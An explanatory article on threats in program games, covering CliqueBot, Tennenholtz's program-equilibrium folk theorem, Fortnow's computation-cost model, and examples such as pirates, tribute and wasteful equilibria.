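# Threats in program games: what agents that read each other's source code can enforce

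## What is a program game, and what is a threat in one?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other players' programs and then picks an action on its author's behalf. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly because a program can make its action depend on the text that will produce the other side's action, which is impossible in ordinary one-off games. A program can therefore reward or punish the other side within a single round.

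### The game underneath

Every program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game. The base game is usually described in normal form, which lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. A player may also choose at random, for instance by taking one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. This is called a mixed strategy, and it is valued by its average payoff.

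The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the version below, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
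|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 0 instead of −1 against a defector), so both defect. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. Both players would get 2 more if they both cooperated, so mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement (a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off).

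To know how much a punishment can hurt, one needs a floor. Suppose the other players stop caring about their own payoffs and try only to hold one player down, while she replies as well as she can to whatever they do. The lowest payoff to which they can hold her is her minimax value. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), calls it her threat point and writes it, for player i, as

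v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let Column cooperate with probability q. Row then gets 3q on average if she defects and 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 if she cooperates, so she defects. Column minimizes her payoff by setting q = 0. Row's minimax value is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is Column's.

The punishers may have to randomise. If a player wins 1 by guessing which hand hides a coin, an opponent who always uses the left hand loses every time, but one who picks a hand at random holds the guesser to an average of ½. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is enough to punish the other player, and a selfish player would defect anyway. In many other games, the action that punishes is not the one a selfish player would choose.

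### Programs in place of actions

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the setting as a base game, in which programs choose actions, and a higher-level game, in which designers choose the programs. If the designers, Row and Column, submit programs A and B, each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action. The payoff table then gives each designer's payoff for that pair of actions. If either program randomises, each designer's payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

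A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the upper game, meaning a set of submitted programs such that no designer gains by replacing only her own. Tennenholtz traces the possibility of something new in that game to John von Neumann's 1945 observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

Program games are defined in terms of programs because letting players see each other's strategies before they act leads to a contradiction, as *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) shows. A strategy would have to be a rule that gives a response to every possible strategy of the opponent, and those strategies are rules of the same kind. Suppose someone had a complete list of these rules. We could then build another rule that, on meeting any rule from the list, takes a different action from the one that rule takes when it meets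 itself. The new rule differs from every rule on the list in at least one case, so the list was incomplete. Programs avoid this problem because a program is a finite text, and we can settle which texts are admissible before asking how they respond to one another. However, some conceivable patterns of response have no program that carries them out.

A program that compares itself with another program needs access to its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language provides this with a keyword, MY PROGRAM, but a program can do without the keyword by using a trick programmers call quining. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a recipe in plain English: write some instructions, then write the same instructions again inside quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to check that the other text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in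 quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes. The text stays finite because the quotation does not have to contain a quotation of itself. Howard's appendix does the same in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and a line reading END.

Programs must also stop. An obvious strategy is to write a program that runs the other player's program and picks the best reply to its action. If both players do this, neither program ever finishes, because each needs the other's result first. Howard therefore requires every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every branch ends in an action, and gives a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program.

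The last assumption, probably the most important, is that the submitted program runs as written. Nobody can edit it after the programs have read each other, so a designer cannot stop her program from carrying out a punishment she now regrets.

### CliqueBot

The simplest program that uses its access to the other program's source code cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), because it cooperates only with its own clique.

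When two copies of CliqueBot meet, each compares the texts, finds them equal and cooperates, so each designer gets 2. Against DefectBot, which ignores its input and defects, CliqueBot finds that the texts differ and defects, so both designers get 0. CliqueBot also defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because their texts differ. CliqueBot's designer then gets 3 and CooperateBot's gets −1.

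The pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium. Row's CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so if Column replaced hers with any other program, she would get at most 0 instead of 2.

Without the clause "otherwise defect", Row's program would cooperate with everyone, and Column would gain by submitting DefectBot and getting 3 instead of 2. The clause is never triggered when both players submit CliqueBot, but it is the only reason neither wants to submit something else. Defection doesn't have to be certain for this to work. If the program defected against other programs only with probability p, a defector would get 3(1 − p) on average, which is no more than 2 when p is at least one third.

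Howard called his version MIRROR. He imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With the payoffs above, each copy of MIRROR scores 8, all from its four games against other copies, and each defector scores 0.

Howard has a decent reply to the objection that two identical programs are really a single player and so face no dilemma. A program could compare only the subroutine that the other uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and ignore the rest of the text, so that two otherwise very different programs would cooperate. One could also write two different programs, each of which recognises the other but not itself.

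The brittleness is harder to dismiss. Howard points out that someone who copies the program but inserts a few extra spaces has created a new type, and the two types defect against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues add that a list of acceptable partners only partly solves the problem, since the programmers must still have anticipated one another's programs. This is the main reason later researchers turned to programs that prove things about each other or simulate each other.

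### Where the idea came from

Several people arrived at CliqueBot separately. R. P. McAfee had it in an unpublished paper of 1984, which Howard discovered only as his own article was about to go to print. Howard's starting point was an argument that Anatol Rapoport had discussed in the 1960s: two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. Howard wanted a model in which one could check this sort of reasoning, and he took the model from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads. (Binmore himself, as LaVictoire and colleagues note, considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.)

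The theory of metagames, which Nigel Howard (a different Howard) published as a book in 1971, is an older idea related to program games. It lets a player make her action depend on her opponent's strategy. Wärneryd places Howard first in a long line of authors, including moral philosophers, who hoped visible strategies could produce cooperation.

Ariel Rubinstein observed in 1998 that the self-recognising program also works in other two-player games. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, extended the construction to any number of players, and proved a folk theorem, a general result about which outcomes such programs can sustain. Critch and colleagues use a more recent term, "open-source game theory", for the study of what programs do when they read each other, whether or not their designers chose them well. This study is broader than the search for equilibria, and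 they mean it to apply to institutions as much as to software, for example when one company reads another's bylaws.

### Threats, promises and warnings

CliqueBot's second clause looks like a threat. Whether it is one depends on a distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) between two uses of "if you do that, I will do this". Sometimes the speaker only reports her own incentives, which is usually called a warning. A shopkeeper who says she will cut her price if her competitor does may be describing what would suit her anyway. In other cases the speaker announces an act that she would have no reason to perform when the time came, such as ramming a car that fails to give way, or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. This is a threat in the full sense. Once it has failed to deter, carrying it out only does damage, and the other side knows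 that.

So the threatener must bind herself beforehand. If she succeeds, she may lose nothing by making the threat, since "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

Like a threat, a promise commits the speaker to an act she would later rather skip, but the act benefits the other side instead of harming it. Schelling (1980) says in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. His example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner is willing to swear to keep quiet, but he has no way to make the oath binding, so the kidnapper can't safely release him.

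What does CliqueBot do, in these terms? The table shows what Column can get from each of three programs that Row might submit.

| Row submits | Column's payoff if she goes along | Column's payoff if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | −1 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 |

Submitting CliqueBot commits Row to both a promise and a threat. The promise is that Column gets 2 if she submits a copy of CliqueBot, whereas she would get −1 for cooperating with DefectBot. This is a real promise because once Column's program is sure to cooperate, Row would do better to defect and get 3. The threat is that Column gets 0 if she defects, whereas she would get 3 for defecting against CooperateBot. "I cooperate if you do" has to contain both, because with the promise alone Column would defect and get 3, and with the threat alone she would gain nothing by cooperating.

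By Schelling's stricter standard, the second half is only a warning, because Row would want to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway. For programs, it is more useful to define a conditional threat broadly, as the part of a program that harms another player if that player's program does not do what is demanded, whether or not this also hurts the punisher. In games with more varied actions, it often does. The punishing clause in Tennenholtz's general construction uses whatever actions hold the deviator down to her minimax value, regardless of how they affect the punishers. Punishments that hurt the punisher are threats even by Schelling's standard, and they work because the program runs as written.

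Schelling remarks that people and nations outside the model have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. A threat is most credible, he says, when it leaves as little room as possible for judgment in carrying it out, and a submitted program leaves no room at all.

Program games still differ in one way from the bargaining Schelling describes. He insists that the threatened party has to hear the threat, but in a program game the designers submit their code at the same time, without seeing each other's. Although Column's program will read Row's threat, Column has to guess the threat when she writes the program, and the definition of equilibrium assumes that she guesses correctly.

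## Which outcomes can threats between programs sustain?

CliqueBot sustains mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz extended the same idea to any finite base game with any number of players. The resulting program can sustain every outcome that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least her minimax value.

### Tennenholtz's program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation asks the same thing of both players, so it is natural for them to submit the same text. Most outcomes give the players different parts, which is awkward for a method that needs identical texts. Tennenholtz's solution is to write everybody's part into everybody's program. A keyword, MY INDEX, gives each program the number of the player who submitted it, so that it can look up the right part. Lightly tidied, the text for n players looks like this, with P1 standing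 for the text of player 1's program:

```
X(i,j) := player j's part in punishing player i     (for every i ≠ j)
X(i,i) := player i's part in the target outcome     (for every i)

IF MY INDEX ≠ 1 and P1 ≠ MY PROGRAM:  DO X(1, MY INDEX); STOP
...
IF MY INDEX ≠ n and Pn ≠ MY PROGRAM:  DO X(n, MY INDEX); STOP

DO X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX); STOP
```

The top line abbreviates n(n − 1) assignments. For each player i, Tennenholtz takes a combination of strategies with which the others hold i to her minimax value v_i, and stores each punisher's part. The next line stores the target outcome. The program then compares every other player's text with its own, skipping the check on its own designer. At the first mismatch, it plays its part in punishing that player and stops. If all the texts match, it reaches the last line and plays its part in the target outcome.

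A game that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* makes a good test case. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. Each can cooperate, defect (try to run off with more than a fair share) or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If at least two hire a lawyer, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third one does. If someone defects and fewer than two hire a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. (A lone pirate who hires a lawyer while the others cooperate pays for it himself and gets 9.)

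Pirates 1 and 2 can always get 14 by defecting unless both of their companions hire a lawyer, so their minimax value is 9. Pirate 3 is in a weaker position. If the other two defect, he gets nothing, and his minimax value is 0. With cooperation by all three as the target, the program stores these actions:

| | Pirate 1's program plays | Pirate 2's program plays | Pirate 3's program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
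| All texts match | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Pirate 1's text differs | – | lawyer | lawyer |
| Pirate 2's text differs | lawyer | – | lawyer |
| Pirate 3's text differs | defect | defect | – |

Any pirate could get 14 instead of 10 by defecting alone if there were no punishments. The punishments reduce the payoff for submitting a different program to 9 for pirate 1 or 2 and to nothing for pirate 3, so all three submit the same text and split the gold evenly.

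Punishing pirate 1 is a threat even by Schelling's strict standard, because it hurts the punishers. Once pirate 1 defects and one companion hires a lawyer, the other companion would get 14 by defecting too, but only 9 by hiring a lawyer as the program requires.

If two players deviate together, the remaining programs act on the first mismatch they find and punish only the lower-numbered deviator. This doesn't affect whether the programs form an equilibrium, since an equilibrium only has to withstand a deviation by one player at a time. But the construction therefore offers no particular protection against two players who change their programs together.

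### The theorem and its proof

Tennenholtz proves in Theorem 2 that every individually rational combination of strategies is the outcome of some program equilibrium. He concludes that program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational, where "feasible" means that independently randomised strategies can produce those payoffs on average.

To prove that the program sustains its target, call the target σ and suppose that each player i gets u_i(σ) ≥ v_i from it. If everyone submits the program, all the checks pass and player i gets u_i(σ). Now let player i alone submit something else. Every other program finds the mismatch and plays its part in punishing i. The programs only test whether the texts are equal, so they respond in the same way to every text she might have submitted instead. Her choice of program therefore comes down to choosing a reply to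 a fixed punishment, and the punishment was built so that her best reply earns v_i. Since

payoff from deviating ≤ v_i ≤ u_i(σ),

she gains nothing.

The proof requires only that no player gains by deviating, so it also covers targets that give a player exactly v_i. In such an equilibrium, that player is indifferent between complying and deviating. Tennenholtz adds in a footnote that real computers store probabilities with limited precision, so in practice the strategies are approximate.

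Players need threats only to sustain outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the base game. If a combination of actions is already a Nash equilibrium, the players can submit programs that ignore their input and play those actions, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

### Can a program push someone below her minimax value?

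Tennenholtz's proof covers only the claim above. For the equilibrium payoffs to be exactly the individually rational ones, it must also be true that no program equilibrium gives a player less than her minimax value. This is not quite obvious, because the definition of v_i lets player i reply to whatever the punishers do, whereas in a program game the punishers' programs read hers and may adapt to it.

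With two players, a theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928 settles the matter. For any finite two-player game,

max over s₁ of (min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂)) = min over s₂ of (max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂)) = v₁,

where s₁ and s₂ are mixed strategies. On the left, player 1 has to commit first and player 2 replies with full knowledge of her probabilities. On the right, player 2 commits first. The order makes no difference to the value, so player 1 has a mixed strategy that earns at least v₁ on average against any reply. She can submit a program that ignores its input and plays this strategy. Player 2's program can read the probabilities but not the result of the random draw, so it can't push her below v₁. An equilibrium that gave her less would therefore not be an equilibrium, since she could switch to this program. In the game in which one player guesses which hand hides a coin, the guesser's safe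 program picks a hand at random, and it wins half the time no matter how clever the hider's program is.

Von Neumann's equation can fail when there are several punishers. Suppose player 3 chooses between A and B, and players 1 and 2 each choose left or right. A pays player 3 one unit unless players 1 and 2 both choose left, and B pays her one unit unless they both choose right. If the punishers randomise separately, they do best by each tossing a fair coin. Each of her actions then pays nothing a quarter of the time, so her minimax value is ¾. If they share one coin and always make the same choice, they can hold her to ½. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) uses coordinated punishment to define the minimax value, and one can compute this version by linear programming. Tennenholtz defines the value with separate randomising, as do Cooper and colleagues.

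The punishers could also hold player 3 below ¾ without a shared coin if a richer programming language let their programs work out player 3's probabilities. Both programs would go left against a program that plays A at least half the time, and right otherwise. A player 3 who submits fixed probabilities would then get at most ½.

Tennenholtz's own language rules this out, because its programs can test whether two texts are equal but cannot analyse what a text does. Every deviating text that differs from all the others gets the same response, and a deviator can always make her text different by adding a redundant command. She can then choose the best reply to that response, which earns her at least v_i because the others randomise separately. The exact characterisation therefore holds in this language for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues also state the theorem as an "if and only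 if" for n players, provided the set of available programs is suitably restricted. For three or more players with more capable programs, the lower limit depends on what the programs can find out about each other and whether they share a source of randomness.

### An unequal Prisoner's Dilemma

None of this requires the outcome to be fair. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, let player 1 cooperate with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Their average payoffs are

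u₁ = 3q − p and u₂ = 3p − q.

Suppose the target is for player 1 to always cooperate and player 2 to cooperate half the time. Player 1 then gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and player 2 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Both submit the same program text, which stores "cooperate" for player 1, "cooperate with probability ½" for player 2, and "defect" as the punishment for each. If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 0. Player 1 would therefore lose at least 0.5 by deviating and player 2 at least 2.5, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

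Player 1 would prefer the pair of CliqueBots, which gives her 2. But she can't move to that equilibrium alone, because submitting CliqueBot against player 2's program would trigger the punishment.

How far can this go? If player 1 always cooperates, her payoff stays at or above her minimax value of 0 as long as player 2 cooperates at least a third of the time:

| Player 2 cooperates with probability | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Can programs sustain it? |
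|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2.67 | yes, barely |
| 1/4 | −0.25 | 2.75 | no |

The payoff pairs that programs can sustain in this game fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (2.67, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2.67). Mutual cooperation produces only one of these pairs, (2, 2). The region also contains poor outcomes such as 0.2 each, which the players get if both cooperate a tenth of the time. The theorem applies equally to these and to the good outcomes.

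### Sharing a coin toss

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the players lose nothing by randomising separately, because some choice of p and q produces any average of the four cells in the payoff table. This depends on the particular payoffs. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers the opera and the second prefers boxing. Going to the opera together gives the first friend 2 and the second 1, going to the boxing together gives them 1 and 2, and going to different places gives them both 0. The natural compromise is to toss a coin to decide which event to attend together, for an average of 1.5 each. If they randomise separately, they often end up in different places, and the best equal outcome they can get is an average of 0.75 each.

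Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover the coin toss. He notes that his result involves no mixing between combinations of programs and leaves that for further study. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, prove a folk theorem for any number of players and get coordinated outcomes by assuming a public source of randomness. They write that their theorem reaches efficiency and his does not, presumably referring to this lack of mixing. The contrast is easy to overstate, because Tennenholtz's programs can sustain the opera every time or the boxing every time, and both are efficient. But they can't sustain an even split between the two.

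Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, showed that two players can get coordinated outcomes without an outside randomizing device. Their model uses abstract commitment devices instead of programs. Each device specifies an action for every device the other player might choose, and the modeller defines the devices so that every pair produces a definite result. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), this avoids the circularity that arises when each player's action depends on the other's.

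In their model the players may choose their devices at random. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, uses a similar technique for ordinary programs, and a simple version of it works for the two friends. Each friend privately tosses a fair coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, into her program. Each program checks that the other program's text matches its own apart from that digit. If the digits are equal, both programs choose the opera, and if they differ, both choose boxing. Neither friend can change the odds by picking her digit deliberately, because the other's digit is still random and the two are as likely to match as to differ. With longer strings of digits, the players can approximate any coordinated lottery.

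Kalai and colleagues also let a player decline to commit. She then plays an action of the base game, and the other player's device cannot respond to which action she picks. The folk theorem still holds when players can opt out in this way. A player who opts out can still get at least her minimax value, because her opponent has to punish her without seeing her action. As Fortnow states the theorem, devices can sustain any coordinated outcome of a two-player game that gives both players more than their minimax values.

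### Charging for computing time

Tennenholtz bans loops, but Fortnow allows any program a computer could run and discounts payoffs for running time. If a program takes t steps, he multiplies its designer's payoff by δ^t, for some δ slightly below 1. He suggests thinking of 1 − δ as about one in a trillion. A program that never finishes gives its designer zero, and all payoffs in the base game are at least zero, so a designer never gains by writing a program that runs forever.

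The designers may choose between programs at random, as the two friends do, but the programs themselves must be deterministic. This makes punishment much harsher, because randomizing no longer conceals a deviator's action. If the other program's text is not the expected one, Fortnow's program runs it to find its action, then picks the action that is worst for the deviator. She can count on only the best payoff she can get from an action that her opponent sees in advance.

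In the coin-guessing game, one player's win is the other's loss. In Tennenholtz's model, each player can guarantee winning half the time, so programs can sustain only an even split. In Fortnow's model, the hider's program can run a deviating guesser's program and put the coin in the other hand, and the guesser's program can run a deviating hider's program and pick the hand that holds the coin. Neither player can then guarantee winning at all. Programs can therefore sustain an outcome in which the guesser wins only a tenth of the time, since she would win even less by deviating.

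Fortnow's theorem is approximate. For any coordinated outcome that respects these lower floors, and any margin of error, there is a δ close enough to 1 for some equilibrium to come within that margin. The small cost of reading the other program accounts for part of the gap. It also eliminates some equilibria altogether, as in this example of Fortnow's:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
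| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Tennenholtz's program can sustain an outcome that gives 1 to the row player and 3 to the column player. Column plays R and Row plays U two thirds of the time, which gives each of them at least her minimax value of 1. But Row can always get 1 by playing U, so no threat can leave her with less. If computation time reduces payoffs, she does slightly better by playing U immediately than by submitting a program that first reads the other one. Fortnow therefore assumes that, for each player, some outcome of the game gives her more than her minimax value, so that a threat can make her worse off.

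Fortnow's programs also work in a game with no Nash equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number, the higher number wins 100, and a tie splits the prize. Whatever strategy one player uses, even a random one, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Fortnow's program names 1 if the other player submitted the same program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and names a number one higher than its answer. A player who deviates gets nothing, so both players submit Fortnow's program and get just under 50 each.

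### Punishing now and punishing later

The name "folk theorem" comes from the theory of repeated games, where many game theorists knew a result of this kind in the 1950s before anyone published it. If the same players meet repeatedly with no known last round and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any average payoff above their minimax values. They do this with trigger strategies, which follow a plan until someone deviates, then punish that player in later rounds. Tennenholtz presents his construction as a way to bring this idea into a game played only once.

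In a repeated game, a player who deviates keeps what she gains in that round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who defects against a trigger strategy gets 3 once and then 0 forever, while one who cooperates gets 2 in every round. If she values each round at δ times the previous one, cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ), and she cooperates only if δ is at least one third. A program punishes in the same round, so the deviator never gets the 3 and the players' patience doesn't matter.

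Punishing later also raises the question of whether the punishers will go through with it. A plan can be a Nash equilibrium even if it relies on a threat that nobody would carry out, because nobody has to if everyone follows the plan. Many theorists therefore also require subgame perfection, which means that each player's strategy must still be in her interest after any history, including one in which somebody has deviated. This requirement would complicate the plan in the pirates' game. After pirate 1 defects, pirates 2 and 3 are supposed to hire lawyers in later rounds, although either of them could get 14 instead of 9 in any such round by defecting. To keep them in line, the plan must also punish a pirate who fails to punish, or reward one who does. Tennenholtz's program needs no such arrangement, because its designer gets no later chance to reconsider.

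In a repeated game, however, the two friends can average 1.5 without tossing coins by alternating between the opera and the boxing each week. Players also need to observe only each other's past actions, whereas a program game requires them to expose their source code and be unable to change it.

### One added space

Tennenholtz's program for n players is as brittle as CliqueBot. Suppose that pirate 3 means to follow the plan but leaves an extra space at the end of a line. The programs of pirates 1 and 2 detect that his text differs from theirs, so they defect. His program detects that pirate 1's text differs from its own, so it hires a lawyer. Pirate 3 gets nothing and the others get 14 each, although all three programs contain the same instructions.

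Typing errors are a smaller problem than disagreement between designers, since careful designers could exchange a file beforehand. Designers who haven't been in touch can disagree about more than they could with CliqueBot, because the program's text also specifies a target outcome and punishments. Even if two designers want the same outcome, their programs will punish each other if they contain different but equally effective punishments.

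No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. For this reason, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, reject the obvious remedy of comparing what the programs do instead of their texts. They instead use a more modest test based on model checking, a technique that engineers use to verify whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a given logical formula. A player's strategy then depends on the other player's action, as in "cooperate if he cooperates, otherwise defect", and the wording of the other player's program no longer matters.

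To make the checking manageable, they use decision trees instead of general programs. Each node of a tree has an action, and each branch has a condition under which the player takes that branch. For a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has one branch for cooperating and one for defecting. The conditions are formulas of temporal logic, which can express that a player takes a certain action now, next, eventually or always, and has matching expressions for the past. A player's condition may refer to what the others will do, and even to her own behaviour.

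This brings back the circularity that text comparison avoids. If each player's action depends on the other's, running the strategies in order can't determine the outcome. Van der Hoek and his co-authors therefore look for coherent outcomes, in which the conditions in each player's strategy justify every action that the player takes. If both players use "cooperate if he cooperates, otherwise defect", mutual cooperation is coherent, because each player's condition is true and calls for cooperation. Against a player who defects unconditionally, the only coherent outcome is mutual defection, so the threat remains. An unconditional cooperator gets cooperation in return, whereas CliqueBot would defect against him because his program's text differs from its own.

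But mutual defection is coherent too, because if both players defect, both conditions are false and both strategies call for defection. The two strategies alone don't determine whether the players get 2 each or 0 each, so something else must determine the outcome before we can say whether submitting them is an equilibrium. Other pairs of strategies have no coherent outcome. If one player cooperates exactly when the other does, and the other cooperates exactly when the first defects, every combination of actions violates one of the strategies. Van der Hoek and his co-authors identify a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome. They also show that deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

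## Can threats make the outcome worse than it would be without them?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, threats between programs never leave a player worse off than she would be without them. Mutual defection gives each player 0, which is also her minimax value, so every program equilibrium gives her at least that much. In other games, a player's minimax value can be far below what she gets in the base game's equilibrium, and threats can then lower her payoff by up to that difference.

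### Tribute

Suppose that A can attack B, and B can pay A. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each cell.

| | B keeps his money | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays peaceful** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 0, −4 | 1, −5 |

A does better by staying peaceful whatever B does (2 instead of 0 if B keeps his money, 4 instead of 1 if B pays). B does better by keeping his money whatever A does (4 instead of 2 in peace, −4 instead of −5 under attack). The base game therefore has only one equilibrium, in which A leaves B alone and B pays nothing.

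Now suppose A submits a program that stays peaceful if B's program pays and attacks otherwise. In the simplest version, the program checks whether B's text consists of the single instruction PAY. B gets 2 if he submits that text and at most −4 otherwise, so he pays. A gets 4, the highest payoff in the table, so she has no reason to change her program either. The pair is a program equilibrium, although B's program contains no threat.

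B can hold A down to a minimax value of 2 by keeping his money, and A can hold B down to −4 by attacking. By the folk theorem, programs can sustain any outcome of independent choices that gives A at least 2 and B at least −4. This includes every partial tribute, in which B pays with some probability p from 0 to 1, A gets 2 + 2p and B gets 4 − 2p. At p = ½ they get 3 each. At p = 0 the outcome is the base game's equilibrium, which is still a program equilibrium.

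The threat can work even if the attack isn't certain. If A's program attacks a non-payer with probability r, B gets on average 4(1 − r) − 4r = 4 − 8r by keeping his money. That is no more than 4 − 2p when r is at least p/4, so a one-in-four chance of attack is enough to extract the full tribute.

B loses 2 compared with the base game and A gains 2, so neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. Tribute is a Nash equilibrium and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. It therefore meets the usual standard for a good equilibrium. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the researchers who used the pirates' game, explains in Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that researchers prove their programs form a Nash equilibrium and usually look for equilibria that are Pareto-optimal.

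Programs can also sustain outcomes that are worse for B and make little sense for A. Suppose that B always pays and A attacks half the time anyway, which gives A 2.5 and B −1.5. A would get 4 by staying peaceful, so to sustain this outcome, B's program has to refuse to pay unless A's program attacks half the time. B is in effect forcing A to attack him. This meets the definition of a program equilibrium, though nobody would design it on purpose.

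### When nobody gains

A cannot end up worse off than in the base game, because her minimax value equals her payoff there. In another invented game, both players can end up worse off. Each player has three actions, and her payoff is the sum of what she gets from her own action and what she gets from the other player's action.

| Action | Worth to oneself | Worth to the other player |
|---|---|---|
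| Normal | 2 | 1 |
| Waste | 0 | 1 |
| Harm | −1 | −5 |

Normal is the best action whatever the other player does, so in the base game both players choose it and each get 3. A player who chooses Waste lowers their own payoff by 2 and gives the other player nothing extra.

Now suppose both players submit a program that chooses Waste if the two texts match and Harm if they don't. Each gets 0 + 1 = 1. A player who submits something else gets at most 2 − 5 = −3, so neither has a reason to switch. Both would prefer the base game's equilibrium, but neither can reach it by changing only their own program. Programs can sustain even worse outcomes in this game. If both programs instead choose Harm half the time and Waste the other half when the texts match, each player gets −2.5, which is still better than the −3 they could get at most by switching.

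*Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example from repeated games. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their settings. They would all prefer 30 degrees, but they all choose 99, and whenever someone goes lower, they all choose 100 in the next round. A prisoner who turns her dial down to 30 for one round lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees in that round, but it rises to 100 in the next. If she stayed at 30 forever, the others could keep the temperature at 99.3, which is still hotter than if she had chosen 99 with everyone else.

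Several commenters asked why anyone would punish a prisoner for doing them a favour. In the dialogue, the prisoners do so because failing to punish also counts as a deviation and leads to another round at 100. A hundred programs that each choose 99 if all their source code matches and 100 otherwise would sustain the same temperature in a single round.

Another objection in the comments is that two prisoners can gain by rebelling together. If both choose 30, the temperature is at most 98.6, so they are better off however hard the others punish them. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the dialogue, also describes the arrangement at 99 degrees as not robust. If the prisoners start at 98 degrees instead, punishment would leave two rebels hotter than before, and it would take three to bring the temperature below 98.

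One commenter suggests a stricter standard, strong Nash equilibrium, which requires that no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. This rules out the waste equilibrium, because the two designers would each get 3 if they both switched to programs that choose Normal. It doesn't rule out tribute, because A already gets the most she can get in any outcome, so B has nothing to offer her for giving it up. Designers who can talk and change their programs together can therefore escape waste, but B can't escape tribute this way.

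A new way to punish can lower everybody's minimax value and make more bad equilibria possible, but it can also make good ones possible. A character in the dialogue concludes that punishment is useless because it adds only bad equilibria. This is true of the waste game, where removing Harm would guarantee each player 3, but not of the pirate example, where lawyers make an even split of 10 pieces of gold each possible. Without lawyers, pirates 1 and 2 could each guarantee themselves 14 by defecting, so no threat could hold them to 10.

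### Why a costly punishment still works

If B keeps his money, A gets 0 by attacking him and 2 by leaving him alone, so B has reason to doubt that she would attack. Ellsberg (1968) uses a similar game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first given as a lecture in 1959. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg says the threatener's problem is to make the threat plausible. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would only make her $500 poorer.

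In an ordinary game where A acts after seeing whether B has paid, A's threat to attack fails. A does better by staying peaceful either way, so B keeps his money. Subgame perfection excludes threats of this kind.

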